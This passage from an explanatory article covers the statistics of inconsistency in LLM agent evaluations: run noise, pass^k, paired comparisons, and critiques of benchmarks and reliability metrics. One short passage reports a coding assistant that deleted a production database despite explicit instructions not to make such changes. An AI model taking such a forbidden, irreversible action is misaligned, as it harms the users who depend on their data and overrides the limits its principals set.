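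The formula can also be used to estimate S from the standard deviation of repeated scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the same benchmark. The standard deviation for each combination was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These values correspond to an S between about 0.05 and 0.32, with a median near 0.23. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

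A few total scores give a poor estimate of run noise, though. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) simulated five runs of 100 questions and estimated the variance both from the five totals and from the individual results. The estimate from the totals was far less stable, with about 500 times the variance of the other. Evaluators should therefore calculate S from the results on each task and convert it with the formula.

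If the grade depends only on the action, two runs that choose the same action get the same grade, so S can't exceed D. Run noise is therefore at most √(D / (2N)), which an evaluator can calculate without an answer key. If D is 0.12 on 100 spots, run noise is at most 2.4 points.

The cap doesn't hold when graders check more than the action. One task in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, was to choose a restaurant that suited everyone at a dinner and name the files that settled the choice. Various models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the models didn't name the required files. Two of these 531 attempts, drawn at random, would differ in restaurant 3% of the time and in grade 41% of the time.

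### The highest accuracy that self-disagreement allows

Suppose each spot has exactly one right action, which the model chooses with probability q. Two runs agree if both choose that action, which happens with probability q², or if both make the same mistake. The agreement rate 1 − d is therefore at least q², so q is at most √(1 − d). The limit also holds for averages over many spots, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average:

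expected accuracy ≤ √(1 − D)

A model with a D of 0.30 can average at most 83.7%. It reaches that limit only if its wrong answers almost never repeat, which is impossible with a short list of actions. At the same D, the limit is 82.8% with three actions, such as folding, calling and raising, and 81.6% with two.

A run can score above the ceiling by luck. If a model at 83.7% is equally likely to be right on every spot, its run noise on 100 spots is 3.7 points, so a score of 88% is quite possible. On 1,000 spots the noise is 1.2 points, and 88% would suggest a mistake. The answer key might accept several actions per spot, as it should in poker when the best strategy mixes actions, or the score and D might come from different settings.

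The ceiling can show that a model makes errors even when nobody has checked its answers. Kimi K3, the judge that decided whether Tamil replies were usable, had a D of 0.12. With two possible verdicts, this limits its average accuracy to 93.6%, whatever the right verdicts are. If that D is typical of its judging, it gets at least six verdicts in a hundred wrong on average. A low D doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong.

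### One score, two kinds of agent

Two agents that both average 70%, like the pair described earlier, can look very different once they have to succeed repeatedly.

| | 0.7 on every spot | Certain success on 70% of spots |
|---|---|---|
| Average single-run score | 70% | 70% |
| S | 0.42 | 0 |
| pass@4 | 99% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 24% | 70% |
| Run noise on 100 spots | 4.6 points | 0 |

A single run of either agent produces a list of roughly 70 passes and 30 failures, with nothing to show which kind of agent produced it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper that applied standard experimental statistics to language model evaluations, gives the relationship behind this. Let A be the average accuracy and V the variance of q from spot to spot. For pass-or-fail results:

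A(1 − A) = V + S/2

One run gives an estimate of A(1 − A), which is 0.21 in this example. All of that comes from S/2 for the inconsistent agent and from V for the consistent one, so a reader with only one run can't work out the run noise of the score. It is at most √(A(1 − A)/N).

A second run resolves most of the ambiguity. The inconsistent agent would change its result on about 42 of the 100 spots, and the consistent one on none. Repeating only ten spots would give a 99.6% chance of seeing at least one changed result from the inconsistent agent.

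Real agents fall between these extremes. LayerLens reports results from Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark that ran each of 507 business workflows 20 times. The strongest model passed 65.36% of the workflows on a single attempt and 25.25% on all 20 attempts. If its chance of passing had been the same for every workflow, it would have passed only about 0.02% of them on all 20. So it must be very dependable on a substantial share of the workflows and erratic on many others.

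### Which tasks did the agent fail?

People often use a single run to find an agent's weak points, which requires the results on individual tasks to be repeatable. The correlation between two runs' results, across tasks, measures this. For any one task the two runs are independent, so the only thing that makes their results move together is that some tasks are easier than others. Their covariance is therefore V. Dividing it by the variance of a single result, A(1 − A), gives:

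r = 1 − S / (2A(1 − A))

The intraclass correlation described earlier, r, is 0.74 for Qwen3.7 Max's two runs. Of the 147 tasks it failed on the first run, it passed 32 (22%) on the second. An engineer who changes the prompt and then reruns only the failures could see 32 tasks pass even if the prompt change had no effect.

Run noise also lowers the measured correlation between an agent's results and any feature of the tasks. Suppose the agent's success probability has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of files in a task. The expected correlation with single-run results is 0.5 × √r, where r is the repeatability, or 0.43 when r is 0.74. Averaging K runs per task raises the repeatability to Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r), so three runs would raise it from 0.74 to 0.90.

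*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured r on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, with 64 runs per question. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, GPT-4o with web search had an r of 0.30 and passed 6.6% of attempts, while GPT-5 with search had an r of 0.63 and passed 44.2%. GPT-5's higher r means that it failed the same questions more consistently. However, these figures imply an S of about 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for GPT-4o, so two GPT-5 runs on the same question were about twice as likely to receive different grades. GPT-4o failed almost every attempt, which kept its S low and the stable differences between questions even smaller.

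Noise on single questions also makes it hard to identify bad questions. Some researchers remove questions that strong models fail and weak models pass. Sida Wang argues that when run noise is high, such a result is not reliable evidence that the question is bad.

### ShellBench as a worked example

ShellBench has enough repeated runs to apply these limits to current models. Koc and colleagues based its 100 tasks on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task has a workspace of files, some outdated or contradictory, and the agent passes only if it meets every criterion. They tested 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each task at each of three effort levels. The results cover 59 of the 60 pairings of model and harness, for a total of 53,100 runs.

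OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%. So in 26.3% of cases it passed some attempts and failed others, even though the task, harness and effort level were the same. In each of these mixed cases, two of the three possible pairs of attempts have different results, so S, the share of all pairs that differ, is 0.263 × 2/3, or about 0.175.

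| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed | S | Run noise, one pass over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 26.3% | 0.175 | 3.0 points |
| Average of all 59 pairings | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% | 33.0% | 0.22 | 3.3 points |

The top three models were 1.1 points apart. GPT-6 Astra came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which passed 61.9% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 61.4%. If an evaluator ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol once on each task, in one harness at one effort level, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, assuming both models vary equally. With a true gap of 1.1 points, GPT-6.1 Sol would score higher about 40% of the time.

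The published averages are much steadier because they pool many runs. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% comes from 4,500 attempts, so its run noise is about 0.4 points. The difference between two such averages has run noise of about 0.6 points, so the gap between first and third place is a little under two standard deviations. Among the harnesses, four averaged between 45.0% and 45.2%, effectively a tie, while Claude Code was clearly lower at 42.9%.

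Koc and colleagues also report how much each pairing's score varied over its three attempts, which allows a check on the formula. Each score covers 300 runs (100 tasks at three effort levels), so the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.7 points for GPT-6 Astra. The five reported values range from 0.3 to 2.5 and have a root mean square of 1.7. Across all 59 pairings, the prediction is 1.9 and the root mean square is 2.1. The small excess could be due to chance or to conditions that affected many tasks in the same attempt, such as a slow server. Koc and colleagues call this variation small, which it is compared with the 44 points between the best and worst models, but it is larger than the gap between the top three.

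In practice, single-run scores were moderately ambiguous. Three pairings each scored 60.0% on single attempts and passed all three attempts on 44.0%, 45.0% and 48.3% of tasks. That figure would have been 21.6% if every task had been equally likely to pass, and 60% with perfect consistency.

Some of the disagreement comes from the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the top three models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When the researchers had the same submissions judged repeatedly, six of 40 received both a pass and a fail. The S of 0.175 therefore reflects inconsistency in both GPT-6 Astra and its judge, and the agent's own rate could be noticeably lower.

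### More tasks or more runs?

So far the tasks have stayed fixed, which suits a company testing an agent on its own 50 workflows. Most readers of a benchmark want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks that aren't in the benchmark. For them, the choice of tasks is a second source of error. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger set. With N tasks and K runs per task, the variance of the score is then:

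V/N + S/(2NK)

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. With a fixed budget of NK runs, the second term stays the same however the runs are divided, so spreading them over more tasks gives a steadier score by reducing the first term. The table shows the total standard error for a budget of 300 runs, using GPT-6 Astra's accuracy and S.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
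|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 150 | 2 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 3 | 4.2 points |
| 30 | 10 | 7.2 points |

Once an evaluator has used every available task, the only way left to make the score more precise is to run each task more times, and the benefit soon shrinks. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 points with one run of each task, 4.2 with three and 3.9 with ten. More runs can't bring it below 3.8.

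More runs help most when S is large compared with V. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so S/2 is 1/6 and V is 1/12. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate question. For the 100 tasks with three runs each, this would give a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 4.2, because it ignores that the three runs share a task. Miller warns against this calculation. The opposite mistake is to report only the variation between repeated runs, which leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks. In Sida Wang's example, one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. Neither score varies between runs, but a different set of questions could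 easily reverse the models' order.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of the example above, setting the temperature to 0 turns each success probability into 0 or 1. The run noise disappears, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. Sida Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was the larger part of the total at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of questions was the larger part at 0.2, but the total barely changed.

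Running each task once gives the most precise score for a given budget, but it makes S impossible to estimate. A reasonable compromise is to run every task once and then repeat a random subset. If S were 0.175, repeating 100 tasks would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.04, enough to tell a fairly steady agent from an erratic one.

### Comparing two agents

If two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task before averaging. Let W be the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the agents' success probabilities, and let S₁ and S₂ be their outcome disagreement rates. The variance of the difference in scores is:

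(W + S₁/(2K) + S₂/(2K)) / N

W is small if the same tasks are difficult for both agents. The run noise doesn't cancel, because the two agents' random draws are independent.

Run noise therefore matters more in a comparison than in a single score. Sida Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise was usually larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired, single-run comparison. Pairing the results or averaging many runs lowers that to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

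Self-disagreement also limits how much pairing can help. The correlation between two agents' single-run results can't exceed √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agents' repeatabilities. If both agents have GPT-6 Astra's repeatability of 0.63, the correlation is at most 0.63. In the simplest case, pairing reduces the number of tasks required by a factor of 1/(1 − correlation), which here is at most about 2.7. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

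### How small a difference can an evaluation detect?

A difference can be statistically significant by luck, so evaluators should also check how small a difference their test could reliably detect. The minimum detectable difference is usually defined as the smallest true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time, if the test also reports a gap 5% of the time when none exists. At those rates, it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

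Miller considers an evaluation of 198 questions, with W at 1/9 and S/2 at 1/6 for each model. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. With ten runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Running two agents like GPT-6 Astra once on each of ShellBench's 100 tasks could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more, even with the tasks treated as fixed. Detecting the 1.1-point gap between first and third place would take about 11,400 runs per model, or 114 per task, compared with the 4,500 per model that ShellBench did. Generalizing the result to other everyday tasks would be harder still. GPT-6 Astra failed a safety criterion 11.1 points less often than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but even with thousands of runs of each model, resampling the tasks gave an interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points for that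 gap.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified an evaluator needs. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 task attempts per agent. The calculations treat the benchmark's 500 tasks as fixed, so these runs can show whether one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but not whether it is better at fixing software in general.

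Kotawala divides the number of questions in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the reported gap between two models. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small for that gap. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of the 40 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and for four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. The MMLU-Pro count rose to six of nine after adjusting for the tendency of questions on the same subject to be passed or failed together. Telling a model at 65% from one at 60% takes 1,028 questions if their results have a correlation of 0.3. Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but Miller derives it for paired comparisons.

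A very small benchmark can have too few tasks to show a significant difference between two agents. A standard paired significance test counts only the tasks on which the agents get different grades. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that significance requires at least six such tasks, all favouring the same agent. On a 60-task benchmark, that is a gap of ten percentage points.

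Sethi's experiment shows how a model's disagreement with itself can be mistaken for an improvement. Sethi tested six methods for rechecking or resampling a model's answers on 60 grade-school mathematics problems. The entire gain came from one problem, the only one on which the model gave different answers when Sethi repeated the identical request at temperature 0. The methods meant to verify answers did not replace any.

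### Do large benchmarks average the noise away?

Run noise matters for the average score only on small benchmarks, because random errors cancel out over thousands of questions. Even for a model with the maximum S, run noise can't exceed half a point on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. The score itself is therefore precise, though Kotawala's results show that such a benchmark can still be too small to support the score gaps that people treat as meaningful.

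Adding more spots doesn't help a single-run score distinguish the two 70% agents. On 10,000 spots, both would score very close to 70% on every run, but one would still pass 24% of the spots four times in a row while the other would pass 70%. The repeatability r doesn't depend on the number of spots either, so a larger benchmark produces more failures, but the same proportion of them are accidental.

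Agent benchmarks also tend to be small, because each task is expensive to build and run. Sida Wang notes that leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Once agents pass a fair share of the tasks, the usual statistics apply, however hard the tasks are. Wang makes an exception for something like an important open problem in mathematics, where a single solution is convincing because it can't be a lucky guess.

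Averages are also of limited use to someone who needs the agent for one particular job. A company that uses an agent to process the same kind of refund every day depends on the agent's success probability for that job, but a benchmark with one run per task contains at most one relevant result. If that result is a pass, it rules out only success probabilities below 5%, at 95% confidence.

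## How does disagreement on single decisions affect an agent's reliability?

An agent that handles a refund reads the request, looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the payment, and it can contradict itself at any of these steps. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and d is 0.05 at each of them. Two runs stay identical to the end only if they agree 20 times in a row:

chance of identical runs = (1 − d)^n = 0.95^20 = 0.36

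| d at each decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

To keep 90% of pairs identical through 20 decisions, d has to be about 0.005.

The formula assumes that d is the same at every decision. If an agent splits evenly on two of the 20 decisions and never varies on the rest, its average d is also 0.05, but only 25% of pairs stay identical. Differences between tasks raise the share of identical pairs. If d is zero at every decision in half the tasks and 0.10 at every decision in the other half, 56% of pairs stay identical.

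### Replaying a saved state

Two whole runs can be compared cleanly only until they first diverge, because after that they face different situations. If the chance that two runs disagree at each decision (d) is 0.05, ten runs provide 45 comparable pairs at the first decision but only about 17 at the twentieth.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by saving the agent's state before each decision, restoring it ten times and recording the action the model chooses each time, without carrying it out. The saved state has to include the conversation, the tool descriptions and any files or databases that the tools can read. Over 20 decisions, this method takes 200 model calls, about as many as ten full runs, but it gives 45 valid pairs at every decision.

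A recorded run covers only one path through the task. To estimate an agent's typical d, the evaluator should save states from several of its runs, so that common situations count for more than rare ones. States from another model's runs could give a different average.

Rabanser and colleagues list saved states among their open research questions, but their purpose is to let an interrupted agent resume its work. They ask whether a checkpoint should hold the full conversation, a summary or an explicit plan. A summary is unsuitable for measuring d because it changes the input.

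Replay can also show what a disagreement costs. The evaluator carries out each competing action in its own copy of the environment, then lets the agent finish the task several times from there. Suppose an agent splits evenly between two actions, and goes on to succeed 90% of the time after one and 50% after the other. It succeeds 70% of the time overall, so the variance of its result is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The choice between the two actions accounts for 0.2², or 0.04, of that variance. The other 0.17 comes from whatever happens afterwards. The same accounting works for a whole task:

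S/2 = sum over all steps of the variance in the chance of success that each step introduces, on average

The steps here include any randomness in the environment and the grader. A decision between two routes with the same chance of success adds nothing to S, however often the agent switches between them.

### Why most divergences do no harm

Many differences in single decisions do not change the outcome. One run of a coding agent may read the failing test first and another may read the source code first, and both may then make the same repair.

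Agents can also recover from a bad step. Suppose an agent goes off course with probability 0.05 at each step and, once off course, recovers with probability 0.5 at each step. After 20 steps, it has about a 9% chance of being off course. If it could never recover, the chance would be 64%.

*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent that searches for documents before answering. On 18 of 120 questions, the agent found the right document only in a later round of searching. In one case, its third search returned a passage that had already proved useless, so the agent put the date back into the query and found the right passage on the fourth search. But an agent that is free to keep searching can also be led to plausible but wrong evidence. On a question about how much customs revenue reached Fujian, the agent scored 2.00, compared with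 4.75 for a system that follows a fixed search procedure.

An agent cannot recover from an irreversible action. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Even the order of two harmless steps can matter. In their example, an agent sometimes checks the stock before charging the customer's card and sometimes charges first. Both orders work if the run finishes, but if the agent charges first and is interrupted before checking the stock, the customer could end up paying for something the shop doesn't have.

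A rare irreversible error barely affects d. If an agent makes such an error in one of every thousand runs, two runs differ on it only 0.2% of the time, and a ten-run test has a 99% chance of missing it. An agent that handles 500 requests a day would still make that error about every other day. Evaluators therefore need to test for such errors directly, by running the agent many more than ten times from the states where they can occur.

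### Where do runs part?

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a system that Adobe had already deployed to answer questions about product documentation. The model decides what to search for, how many searches to run and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, documents and settings. Each question had one known page that answered it.

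| Was the correct page among those retrieved? | Share |
|---|---|
| In at least one of the ten runs (of questions) | 69.4% |
| In an average run (of all runs) | 61.5% |
| In all ten runs (of questions) | 50.9% |

The system therefore found the page in some runs but not others on 18.5% of the questions, which puts S for retrieval between 0.04 and 0.10. If it had the same 61.5% chance of finding the page on every question, it would have found the page in all ten runs on fewer than 1% of them. Most of the failures came from the 30.6% of questions on which the system never found the page.

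A run that misses the page can still answer correctly, because another page may contain the same information. Gupta and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether the answers in each pair of runs were equivalent. The answers differed in 8,092 of the 33,255 possible pairs, a D of about 0.24. For each of these pairs, the researchers lined up the two trajectories and found the first step where the runs acted differently.

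| First difference between the runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Searches (number, type or content) | 43.9% |
| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps or rounds of searching in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of searches in the first round alone accounted for 20.1%. For example, when asked about admin and usage reporting in one product, the system ran four searches in one run and three in another. In 185 pairs, the two runs followed the same steps and then stated directly contradictory facts.

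Search planning is the most common first difference between runs in Gupta and colleagues' data, but this does not establish their conclusion that it is the main cause of the inconsistency. They looked for differences only in pairs of runs whose answers were not equivalent. If a difference such as three searches against four is just as common in pairs with equivalent answers, it may have little to do with why the other answers differ. The method also assigns each pair to its earliest difference, even if a later one caused the answers to differ. An evaluator could use replay to fix the number of searches and see whether the answers still differ. The researchers suggest making such planning decisions deterministic but have not tested this.

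Letting the model plan its own searches did not help it find the page more often than a simpler system that retrieved once and then answered, which had a hit rate of 61.8%. The judge scored the agent's answers 22.6 percentage points higher for completeness, but the share of its claims that the retrieved documents supported was 12.8 points lower.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studies agents that act through structured tool calls, such as calls to send an email or create a calendar event. Six models, led by the now superseded GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so differences between runs started with the models.

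Tool-sequence similarity, which measures how closely two runs match in the tools they call and the order of the calls, averaged 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument consistency, the overlap in the details the agent passes to the tools, averaged only 0.69. Yagubyan also counted 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task in ten runs, depending on the model. Mehta and colleagues had found a similar range, 2.0 to 4.2, in question-answering agents.

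Vague requests made agents less consistent. On tasks such as "What should I focus on this week?", argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, because such questions have several good answers.

Models were correct more often on tasks where they called similar sequences of tools from run to run. Model-task pairs with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 produced correct runs 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. The consistency of the arguments passed to the tools had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the choice of tools is a warning sign, but that variation in arguments is mostly harmless, since searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same person.

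Part of this result follows from the scoring method. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so a run that skipped one both failed and lowered the similarity. Arguments only had to match loose patterns. In one task, the body of an email had to contain "3pm", but the rest of the wording could vary without affecting the grade. The correlation between tool-sequence similarity and correctness was modest, at 0.32. Because the comparison is between pairings, it doesn't show that an unusual run is more likely to fail than a typical run of the same model on the same task. Task difficulty could cause both the variation and the failures.

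About 60% of first divergences happened in the first two steps, and Yagubyan recommends that companies monitor those steps by comparing them with a reference run. But the tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged only three tool calls. In a run of three or four steps, a constant chance of diverging at each step would put between half and three-quarters of first divergences in the first two, so the result isn't evidence that agents are especially unstable at the start. It also may not apply to tasks with 50 steps.

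### The Princeton framework

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University break reliability down into four dimensions and twelve metrics. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers consider the frequency and severity of failures separately. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics | How they combine |
|---|---|---|
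| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Average of outcome, trajectory and resource scores, where the trajectory score averages the two action metrics |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, after changes to data formats and tools, and after rewording, each divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 | Average of the three |
| Predictability | Calibration (does stated confidence match the success rate?), discrimination (is confidence higher on tasks the agent passes?), Brier score | Brier score only |
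| Safety | Compliance (share of tasks without a rule violation), harm (how mild the violations are) | 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm) |

The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and an agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of cases could still score well.

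The consistency metrics compare repeated runs of the same task, and most then average the results over tasks:

outcome = (2q − 1)², where q is the observed pass rate

mix of actions = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs

order of actions = 1 − average of (edit distance / length of the longer run)

resources = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action appears in two runs. It is 0 if the proportions are the same and 1 if the runs have no action types in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose one run checks the stock, charges the card and ships the order, while another charges, checks and ships. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1 − 0, or 1. Matching the order takes two substitutions in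 a sequence of three actions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues found throughout their results that agents chose similar types of action on each run but varied the order.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If an agent's cost, time and number of calls each have a standard deviation of half their mean, its resource score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

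To measure consistency, the researchers ran each instruction five times with the same wording. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, but used those only to measure robustness to rewording. Even with the same instruction, the inputs weren't fully identical across runs after the first step. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, whose replies can vary between runs, and GAIA tasks can require browsing websites that change. The consistency scores may therefore include some variation that the agent didn't cause.

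### Can a consistency score ignore accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. The results of an agent that passes half its attempts can vary more than those of an agent that passes 95%, so comparing raw variances would favour the more accurate agent. The formula in their preprint, described earlier, was meant to correct for this.

Dividing by q(1 − q) can't work for a single task. A pass-or-fail result always has exactly that variance, so the division removes the variation the metric should measure. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that updates the results, uses the corrected formula, equivalent to 1 − q(1 − q)/0.25. It divides by 0.25, the largest variance at any pass rate, so it no longer adjusts for accuracy.

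Two hypothetical agents illustrate the effect. One has a 90% chance of success on every task and the other has a 50% chance, so each is as erratic as its accuracy allows. The first scores 0.64 for outcome consistency and the second scores 0. Dividing by the variance across the whole benchmark is a better adjustment. This gives the repeatability r described earlier, which is 0 for both agents.

One agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 71.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.71, while another has an accuracy of only 16.7% but an outcome consistency of 0.80. The second looks steadier, but the variation in each agent's results is about 35% of the maximum possible at its accuracy. The comparison is rough because the figures combine two benchmarks, but it suggests that the second agent's consistency score is higher mainly because it fails so often.

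### A general measure for pairs of runs

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, put many of these measures into one framework. The user chooses a function k that rates the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1, then averages it over all pairs of runs:

U = average of k(y_i, y_j) over all pairs of different runs

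This kind of average is called a U-statistic. If k is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise, U is the share of agreeing pairs used earlier to estimate d. Other choices of k can give partial credit, so that a raise to 25 chips counts as closer to a raise to 30 than to a fold. Raj and colleagues show that the two Princeton trajectory metrics correspond to particular choices of k. Averaging U over many tasks gives a benchmark score, and the spread of U between tasks gives the score's standard error.

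The paper also proposes a significance test for whether an agent is perfectly consistent, but this adds little. Perfect consistency means that every pair has a similarity of 1, so a single pair below 1 disproves it. If no such pair appears, the estimated standard error is zero and the test statistic is undefined. A company would learn more from testing whether consistency exceeds a useful threshold, such as 0.95.

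The larger difference from the Princeton approach is that Raj and colleagues allow the runs to use either identical prompts or altered ones, assuming the alterations shouldn't change what the agent does. They ran each prompt three times and compared passes and failures between the original and altered versions, so low consistency could come from variation between repeated runs or from the alterations. One alteration required an agent built on Kimi-K2, a Moonshot AI model, to write its function calls in a different data format, XML instead of JSON. Its accuracy fell to 0.1% and its consistency was 0.345. Nearly all the XML runs failed, so they must have agreed with one another almost perfectly, and the disagreement came from comparing them with the original runs.

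For whole trajectories, the paper offers a measure that does separate the two sources, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the original runs + average similarity within the altered runs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Random variation between runs lowers all of these averages and cancels out, leaving the effect of the alteration. If k only checks whether two runs received the same grade, the result is 2(q₁ − q₂)², twice the squared term that earlier distinguished rewording from repetition.

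Raj and colleagues also argue that late deviations matter more than early ones, since an agent should explore at first and then settle on a plan. They test this with an edit distance that gives more weight to later steps. For a coding agent built on GPT-5-mini, the extra weight raised the consistency score from 0.58 to 0.74, so its runs differed mostly near the start. For the Kimi-K2 agent on data-transformation tasks, it lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.36, so its runs differed more towards the end. Comparing the weighted and unweighted scores helps locate where runs differ, but a step's position is a poor guide to its importance, since deleting a database does the same damage at step 2 as at step 40.

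### Does consistency deserve its own score?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy ensures consistency only when it is nearly perfect, in reply to the common objection that measuring accuracy is enough. Below that level, a company can't tell from accuracy alone whether it can send a known set of difficult tasks to a person or has to check everything. This matters more for an agent that issues refunds by itself than for a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reviews.

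The harder problem is that an agent can score well on reliability while failing. An agent that fails every task in the same way has perfect consistency, and if it also predicts that it will fail, it has perfect predictability. On the tracker, the two agents with accuracies of 71.1% and 16.7% have the same overall consistency score, 0.72. Similarly, in Raj and colleagues' data-transformation tasks, agents used their tools in nearly the same proportions on every run but were consistently wrong.

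Outcome consistency can also miss obvious contradictions, because it uses only passes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who had asked the same question. They say that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem, but ten wrong answers would score a perfect 1. D would have detected that the answers differed.

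Optimising for a consistency score is also risky, because the score can improve while performance gets worse. Adobe's retrieval system finds the correct page only sometimes on 18.5% of questions. If it never found the page on those questions, its outcome consistency would be perfect, but its hit rate would fall from 61.5% to 50.9%. Reporting the share of tasks an agent always passes, sometimes passes and never passes would make this visible. For Adobe's system, those figures are 50.9%, 18.5% and 30.6%, and the change would move all the questions in the second group to the third.

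## Are more capable models more consistent?

An agent can become more consistent by failing more often, so any comparison of strong and weak models must first account for the limits that accuracy alone places on consistency. On a benchmark with average accuracy A, S can't exceed 2A(1 − A), a limit that is highest at 50% accuracy. The table shows this limit and the lowest possible outcome consistency, 1 − 2S, at each accuracy.

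| Average accuracy | Highest possible S | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.96 |

How often a model can contradict itself rises as its accuracy goes from 5% to 50%, then falls almost to zero as accuracy reaches 99%. GPT-6.2 Astra's low S on Humanity's First Exam is therefore largely a result of its 97.8% accuracy, and is weak evidence of how consistent the model would be on harder questions.

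This hump appears only when measuring the consistency of passes and failures. The limit derived earlier for D, 1 − A², falls steadily as accuracy rises. It is close to 1 for a very weak model with many possible actions, 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.02 at 99%.

The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, described earlier, show why "more consistent" is ambiguous. GPT-5 was far more accurate, but its S was about twice as high. To find out whether capability makes models steadier, researchers need to compare S with its ceiling:

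relative variation = S / (2A(1 − A)) = 1 − r

Relative variation was 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 varied much less than its accuracy allowed.

### Fifteen agents on the Princeton tracker

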